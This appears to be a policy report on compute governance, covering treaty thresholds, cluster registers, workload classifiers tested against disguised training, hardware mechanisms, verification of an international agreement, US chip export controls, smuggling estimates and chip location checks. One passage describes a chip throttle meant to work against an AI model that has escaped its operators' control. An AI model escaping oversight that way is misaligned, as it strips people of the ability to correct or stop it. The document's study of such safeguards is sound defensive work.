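*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold more than 6,000 times lower, at 16 H100-equivalents. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

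The registration threshold of sixteen H100s follows from those limits. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that peak rate they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, and real runs are slower. A banned run would be impractically slow on fewer chips. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

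A threshold this low needs a careful definition of a cluster, or owners could divide their chips on paper to stay under it. The draft counts chips together if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. It also sets a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, so a group of slower chips with a lot of memory can count too.

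Each country would have 120 days to move its registered clusters into declared facilities and list every chip's location, type, serial number and connections. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, which would stop owners from reporting working chips as scrap.

Better algorithms would weaken this threshold, as they do training-compute thresholds. If progress cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would soon have to register home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as impractical. They propose restricting research on AI algorithms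 too, so the register would work for long only if governments also accepted a much more controversial rule.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that training spread over many small sites could escape rules based on cluster size. Rahman recommended whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for both the memory and the computing power of clusters.

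### Knowing the customer

A register identifies the owner of a cluster but not the developer renting it. A know-your-customer rule can supply the missing information if it requires the cloud provider to find out who ultimately owns each large customer and what the customer wants the chips for. Banks have similar duties under money-laundering law.

Providers already hold much of the information. They record which chips a customer used and for how long so they can send a bill, and how the chips were connected so they can run the network. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. The method can fail when a customer divides the work among several providers or countries, because each provider sees only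 its own share. It also misses companies that own their chips, since they have no provider to report them.

American export law recently gave data centres a strong reason to ask these questions. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

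The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At the chip speed in the European Commission's worked example, that many chips would take around ten months to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule addresses two easy ways around it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. An operator therefore has to trace who owns its customers and add up what they use across sites. Those already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The law firm advises operators to review their customer checks. It expects how sites are added together to be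 a main subject of public comments, which are open until January 2027.

These checks suit a small number of customers renting thousands of chips for months. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a provider running inference, by contrast, receives vast numbers of short requests, many from other software. Checking the identity behind each one would be slow, and monitoring what people ask a model intrudes on their privacy far more than recording that a company rented a cluster.

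### Telling training from other work

Knowing the customer still doesn't show whether the chips are training a model. Workload classification is an attempt to determine this from physical measurements, without reading the customer's code. Training takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, because it includes a backward pass. It also uses power and memory in a different pattern.

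Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well this works when somebody is trying to hide the training. Their monitor reads nine signals from each Nvidia chip once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data going to and from the host computer

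The chips already produce these readings, so collecting them doesn't slow jobs down. An alternative method that uses a debugging tool makes jobs take at least 13 times as long.

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power exceeds some level, to a window of readings that is usually 30 seconds long. Together the trees produce a probability that the chip is training a model. A regulator looking for secret training could act on a low probability and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider worried about annoying its customers could wait for a higher probability.

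The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. They included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs, and 185 runs of other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. They also left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family, to see how well it would detect a new kind of disguise.

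| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% of readings classified correctly |
| Chip model absent from the classifier's training data | Over 99% correct |
| Unfamiliar disguises, average | 95.2% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises on several chips at once | At least 99.6% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises by someone who had studied the classifier | 43–87% detected |

These results are good, and they fill a gap Ansari noted in April, when nobody had systematically tested classifiers against evasion. But the headline figure overstates how well the method would work for a regulator, because most runs in the test collection were training, whereas a regulator would be looking for something rare. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. If that rate held for whole jobs, and one job in a thousand were covert training, then among 10,000 jobs it would correctly flag about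 ten and wrongly flag around 300, so a flag could justify asking questions but not imposing a fine.

The last row of the table shows that, before the researchers retrained it, the classifier missed up to 94 per cent of training by an opponent who knew how it worked. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and keep updating it.

The largest test also used a single machine with eight chips, whereas frontier clusters have hundreds of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger jobs to be easier to spot, because chips that train together exchange data in a recognisable way. That is plausible, but it needs testing on a real cluster.

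Even a perfect classifier would only detect whether a chip was training, not which model it was training or whether the run had crossed a legal threshold. To rule out a forbidden run, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows that too few chip-hours are unexplained for one to have taken place. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has about 7.3 million chip-hours in a month. At the Commission's example speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 570,000 chip-hours. The operator would therefore have to account for at least 92 per cent of the month's total, and more if its software used the chips more efficiently.

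The paper also assumes that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a tenant who doesn't control the hardware. But an owner hiding training from a government could feed the monitor false numbers unless the chip prevented it.

### Building the checks into the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to solve that problem, and Ansari's survey gives the clearest picture of their progress. It sorts the twenty mechanisms by function: monitoring reveals what chips are doing, verification proves that a claim about them is true, and enforcement prevents or punishes a violation. Some are administrative tools that need no special hardware. Ansari rated each mechanism from published evidence and chose the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Several appear more than once in the table because a simple version is further along than a secure one.

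| | Deployable now | Near term | Needs research and development | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records; power data; trade data; workload classification with a cooperative operator | Know-your-customer rules; chip registers; location checks by software; workload classification against evasion | Meters on the chip that count operations | |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Attestation with existing commercial features | Attestation that resists a hostile state; proof of how a model was trained; a separate guard processor for each chip | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |
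| Enforcement | Cloud providers refusing service; export controls; licences that rely on reporting | External limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces | Limits on links built into the chip |

Most of the tools that are ready depend on cooperation from the company or country under inspection, and the tools that would work without trust are years away. For on-chip meters, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers started today, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

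**Secure attestation** lets an inspector see what a chip has run, using a record the owner can't forge. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot loads only system software with an approved signature. That software can log the programs and data the chip processes and sign the log with the key. Altering the log afterwards would invalidate the signature.

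In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain how such records could confirm that particular code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector test the model without seeing it. The inspector and the developer each send encrypted material to a program that both have examined, and the chip returns only a signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

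Nvidia's H100 already has a version of these features, but Ansari notes that it didn't cover jobs running across several chips, so it couldn't be used for any large training run. Nvidia planned to add multi-chip support to later products. Attestation can prove that a model used a certain amount of compute, but not whether the result was harmful (*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents*, 2026), and better engineering won't change that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore treats attestation as one layer among several, most effective alongside reporting rules and institutions that can act on what it reveals.

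**Limits on links between groups of chips** remove the need to inspect the work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that specify how to change each parameter. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, one full set at two bytes per number is about 810 gigabytes, while a thousand-token answer to a user is a few kilobytes. A slow connection can therefore carry answers easily but makes training across groups very slow.

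An American proposal would have capped the outside connection at one gigabyte a second. At that speed, sending one set of gradients would take more than 13 minutes. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with access to the building could impose such limits using slightly modified existing equipment. Ansari agrees that external limits are feasible soon, but calls limits built into chips speculative and doubts that either kind will stay useful, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without also crippling legitimate scientific computing.

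**Selective throttling** would slow AI work when something has gone wrong. Ma and Forzani (2026) published the design with two Princeton colleagues in July, in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They wanted an alternative to a full shutdown, which stops every job on the chip, including harmless ones. The throttle sits in the circuitry, with no connection to the software, because it is also meant to work against an AI model that has escaped its operators' control and can rewrite any software it can reach.

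The design has four controls, all in the chip's memory system, and they need very little extra circuitry. Three act on the cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, by reducing its size, adding a delay or restricting the flow of data from it. The fourth limits how fast each processor core can read its own local memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size made a model read prompts 80 per cent more slowly but barely affected how fast it wrote answers. Multiplying the delay by eight mainly slowed the writing instead. An operator could therefore choose which activity to slow, and the chip would settle at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

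An 80 per cent cut means that a one-hour task takes five hours. That might give people time to investigate, but a dangerous model would still finish. The researchers leave open how anyone would detect the danger and who could trigger the throttle. They have only simulated the throttle. It requires new circuits, so nobody could add it to the millions of chips already in use.

### Checking an international agreement

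Within one country, a regulator can combine modest technical checks with fines, subpoenas and the threat of prison. Rival states have to rely more on the technical checks, because each government has to satisfy itself that the other isn't cheating.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, break the problem into two tasks. The inspecting side must confirm that the other country's declared computing was what it claimed, and that the country did no large-scale computing that it didn't declare. They limit this to uses of thousands of chips for several months, and describe six layers of evidence:

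| Layer | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work |
| Sensors | Power and similar readings, to check that the declared work adds up |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts |
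| National intelligence | Evidence of hidden sites, gathered without the other side's help |

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each would hand over its cluster register, and inspectors would compare the serial numbers with the chips in the racks. Each would then declare what its clusters had been doing. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. Network taps would reveal traffic that didn't fit the declaration, and power readings would show whether the chips had done more work than their owner admitted. For clusters missing from the register, the inspectors would depend mainly on intelligence agencies and people willing to talk.

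The argument for using several layers is that a violator has to evade all of them. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is fair for a declared data centre but doubtful for a hidden one, where inspectors have installed no taps or sensors and older chips may contain no useful security features. Three of the six layers would then fail together, and the remaining three, with the same odds, would miss one violation in eight.

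Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible way to deal with every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could defeat the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes disloyalty. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that governments willing to admit inspectors could do much of the checking by hand. The MIRI draft would also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, with automated checks replacing some visits later.

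Other designers want the hardware to stop violations as well as reveal them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a chip register and know-your-customer checks with chips that halt after a set number of operations or need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. They argue that unenforced rules would be ignored and that enforcement without verification would invite secret violations. They concede that several parts don't exist yet. The political will is missing too, as the MIRI draft says of its own plan.

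### What companies and countries would be risking

A developer's trained model may be its most valuable asset, and inspections bring outsiders close to it. The less intrusive designs limit what inspectors can see. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor never sees the model, the data or the code, and Confidential Computing can reduce an inspector's findings to a single word. Power readings still reveal when a company is training and how hard its chips are working, which a competitor would like to know. The MIRI draft goes much further, requiring developers to show inspectors all of their training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors couldn't take storage devices away, but they could remember what they had read, and the draft acknowledges that sensitive information might leak.

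Ordinary people are protected from monitoring mainly by the high threshold. Baker and colleagues' scheme starts at thousands of AI chips, and hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth. That protection weakens if better algorithms lead regulators to lower the threshold, or if regulators extend monitoring to inference, where the data are about what individual users ask.

The security of the chips is a more immediate problem. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

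Ansari replies that the hardware needn't be unbreakable. For a company, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could open up a chip and alter it, but altering thousands would be extremely laborious, and inspectors who examined a random sample would probably find traces. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. The argument is persuasive for tampering with one chip at a time, but much weaker against a state that plants a flaw in every chip at once, at the design stage or in the factory. That second case is the one that matters between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's chips. Baker and colleagues see this as a reason to put the checks in separate devices that both sides have examined.

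Remote shut-off raises the largest political objection. Whoever controls the licences could disable another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, if they ran on the same chips. At present that power would fall mostly to the United States, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to refuse it. Scher and colleagues face a related objection, that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They answer that an unregulated race is worse, because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of a superintelligent AI. That will convince readers who already expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would have to accept a definite increase in state power to prevent something that may not happen. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency, which would help whether or not superintelligence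 is near.

The usual safeguard against abuse of a shut-off is to require several governments to agree, but who benefits depends on what they must agree to. If they must all approve each licence renewal, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing. Requiring them all to approve a shutdown instead lets a country that is breaking the rules protect itself. The MIRI draft has a similar problem with inspections. Its executive council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, approves inspections of suspected violations by consensus. As worded, this would apparently let either country block an inspection of itself, though the other's intelligence agencies would be free to keep looking.

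Baker and colleagues suggest that each country issue licences to its own chips, using a small set of machines that the other side could watch but not control. A government that broke the agreement could keep its chips running, but it couldn't license them in secret.

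## Controlling who gets the chips and checking where they are

Since October 2022 the United States has limited what Chinese developers can build by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. It did so without waiting for an agreement with China. The controls work only if the chips stay where the government allowed them to go, but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them into China.

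### What makes a chip restricted

American rules classify a chip by its total performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, as CSET's *A Growing Yard* explains. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

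Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its score as 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so using 8-bit numbers would give about the same score.

Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence to be exported to China if its performance score is 4,800 or more. The rules also use performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to cover small, advanced chips that a buyer could otherwise combine to do the work of one large chip.

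A seller can export a restricted chip if BIS grants a licence, which it decides under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they have no default answer. The rules also cover resale between foreign countries. They extend to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, because they would otherwise miss most AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

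### From denial to case-by-case review

American policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on all advanced chips above set performance limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits and wider scope |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing; the government never enforces it |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
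| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licence required for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is comfortably within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, only just meets the first.

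The rule requires that the chip be on sale in the United States, that an independent laboratory there test it, and that the Chinese buyer have procedures for screening its own customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The hope is that Chinese companies will keep depending on American chips.

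### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could legally get around the export limits by renting computing power. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that Chinese companies couldn't import and rent them to a Chinese developer.

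The November rule ended that freedom above a limit of about 758 H100s. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. To use the exemption honestly, an operator must know that chips rented for recommending videos aren't training a language model, so the rule has the same difficulty as workload classification.

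The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators may face trouble over contracts they signed before the rule existed. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that export law doesn't stop a Chinese company's American operations from buying the same chips inside the United States.

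### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner doesn't name the source of the estimate, but it is close to Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips in *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000.

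Many of the smuggled chips were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI puts their combined computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure by estimating it in two ways.

The first estimate starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI's analysts collected cases from indictments and press investigations, covering about 157,000 chips. Two cases make up most of the total:

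- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 80,000, through a front company.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports.

Courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its analysts lowered the total to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China. They then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

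The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling restricted chips isn't illegal. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers. The analysts assumed that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI simulated both estimates and combined them, giving more weight to the first.

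The two results are similar, but this only weakly confirms them, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate matters most. If investigators find 10 per cent of smuggled chips, the known cases imply a total eight times as large as they would at 80 per cent. Epoch AI is much more confident about the lower end, because prosecutors and journalists have already alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted.

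Chips are easy to divert because they often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace some of the routes, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

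### Timing a signal to locate a chip

Location verification means checking where an exported chip physically is. The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
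3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to go there and back, so the formula divides by two:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In optical fibre, light moves at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to about 1,000 kilometres.

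The shorter distance is more realistic, because most internet traffic goes through fibre. But a determined smuggler could use a radio link, whose signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so an inspector who wants to be certain should use 1,500 kilometres. The chip will usually be much closer than either figure, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

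If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply means the chip is not in China, because the nearest sizeable Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Singapore to forward each message to the real chip in China, but the extra journey would delay the reply, and delay can only make a chip look farther away.

The test has to be much stricter close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so the server checking a data centre there would have to be nearby, and the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond. Replies to several servers can also narrow down the location, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

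Timing a chip's replies lets an honest owner show that the chip is in an allowed place, and gives investigators a list of chips whose owners haven't done so. A slow or missing reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, since the network may be congested or the machine may be broken or switched off. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export enforcement.

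The main technical weakness is that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key and put it in another machine. That machine could then answer location checks from Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

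The method looks cheap compared with the trade it is meant to control. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus the cost of updating the software on the chips. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so the government might not need its own.

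### Inspections and company statements

In the CSET report that Tavenner discusses, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare the timing method with the alternatives by asking whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | Delay in a signed reply from the chip | Meets all four criteria |
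| Physical inspection | An inspector's visit to the data centre | Meets all four criteria |
| Video or mail-in inspection | Material that an inspector examines remotely | Not secure enough |
| Inventory software | The owner's management system | Not secure enough |
| GPS | Satellite signals | Not secure enough |
| Network topology | The networks the chip connects to | Not secure enough |

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and counted how many diverted chips physical inspections and timed signals would each find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timed signals did, though this result depends on the range of assumptions the researchers tried. They would still use inspections to follow up suspicious cases, because someone has to go and look when a chip stops responding.

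Inspections are more useful if BIS has enough staff to do them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes BIS as having a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but IAPS doesn't think that would fully close the gap. BISI notes that smugglers can also pass an audit by moving the real servers elsewhere and showing inspectors non-working replicas.

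Asking a company where its chips are costs almost nothing, but the answer is only as reliable as the company. According to the Supermicro indictment, the buyer named on the orders couldn't have stored or used so many servers. A form signed by that buyer would have been worthless, but a visit or a few thousand late replies from the chips would have raised suspicion. Even so, the January 2026 rule relies partly on buyers to screen their own customers.

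None of these methods reveals who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A government needs customer checks to find that out, so the remote-access rule and location verification complement each other. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. That objection is less persuasive, because occasional checks would be enough to catch smugglers.

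### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of location check a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it covers the two export categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Its main provisions are:

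- **Within a year of becoming law:** the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.
- **Also within a year:** the department must issue a rule on reporting to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.
- **Within two years:** the department must assess stronger mechanisms.
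- **Within two years of that assessment:** the department may require the stronger mechanisms, but doesn't have to.

The original bill allowed only 180 days for each of the first two steps. It also required the department to adopt any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate. Under the March version, those might not arrive until about four years after the law passes.

The bill defines a mechanism broadly, including "periodic on-site audits" as well as software and hardware features, and Commerce can decide which is enough. A department under pressure from industry could therefore comply without requiring any timed signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects to the word "periodic", because owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at short notice. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but wouldn't require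 it to. Without such a record, inspectors would have less to check a suspicious shipment against.

Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, argues that vague wording and weak enforcement could make the bill miss its security goals while harming the American chip industry. Foreign customers may not want chips that can be used to monitor them. CSIS notes that Chinese officials have already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its products. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and would notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit government surveillance, but the company that sold a suspicious chip would be the first to judge the evidence.

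Industry lobbyists have called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which includes chip-tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote within days, and the Senate must also approve it. If the March deadlines are kept and the president signs the bill in December,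 the first checks could begin as late as December 2027.

Beyond tracking, the defence bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and, for 18 months, ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. It would also require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, so a future administration couldn't simply withdraw the November rule. Another part, the MATCH Act, would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, although negotiators softened it.

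### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. On that estimate, China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little under a tenth of the world total, and would have had about 1.3 million without smuggling.

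Controls on manufacturing equipment have also limited China's ability to make up the shortfall. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling fairly advanced chips by July 2022 without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. But the controls kept its output to the low tens of thousands of silicon wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned, according to an issue brief from ICLE, an American law and economics research centre.

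It is harder to show that fewer chips have meant worse models. ICLE describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote software to overcome the slow connections of the H800, a chip it could buy legally. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already shown that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP supports the point about algorithms.

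However, extra chips are still useful when methods are efficient. A company with ten times the compute can use the same methods, run many more experiments and serve more customers. The evidence therefore fits the view that controls have slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can observe how they would have done without controls, and some of their efficiency gains would probably have come anyway.

A more serious objection is that controls backfire by driving China to build its own chip industry. Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools at home, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The controls may well have started or accelerated that effort. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that allowing H200 sales helped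 Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and didn't appear to change China's push for self-sufficiency. If China will pursue its own chips either way, the United States gives up an advantage by allowing the sales and gets little in return.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that every AI chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for American companies, because the factories that make these chips are running short of capacity. This applies even to the older H200, which competes with newer chips for the same manufacturing capacity.

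By late November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). That was more chips than smugglers had moved in two years. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the stockpile is roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. Letting them in would add almost a third to the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

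Location checks would not keep China from getting chips that the American government had agreed to sell it. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy told Transformer that tracking chips makes sense only while the government still wants to keep them from China.

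## Auditing how AI companies spend their compute

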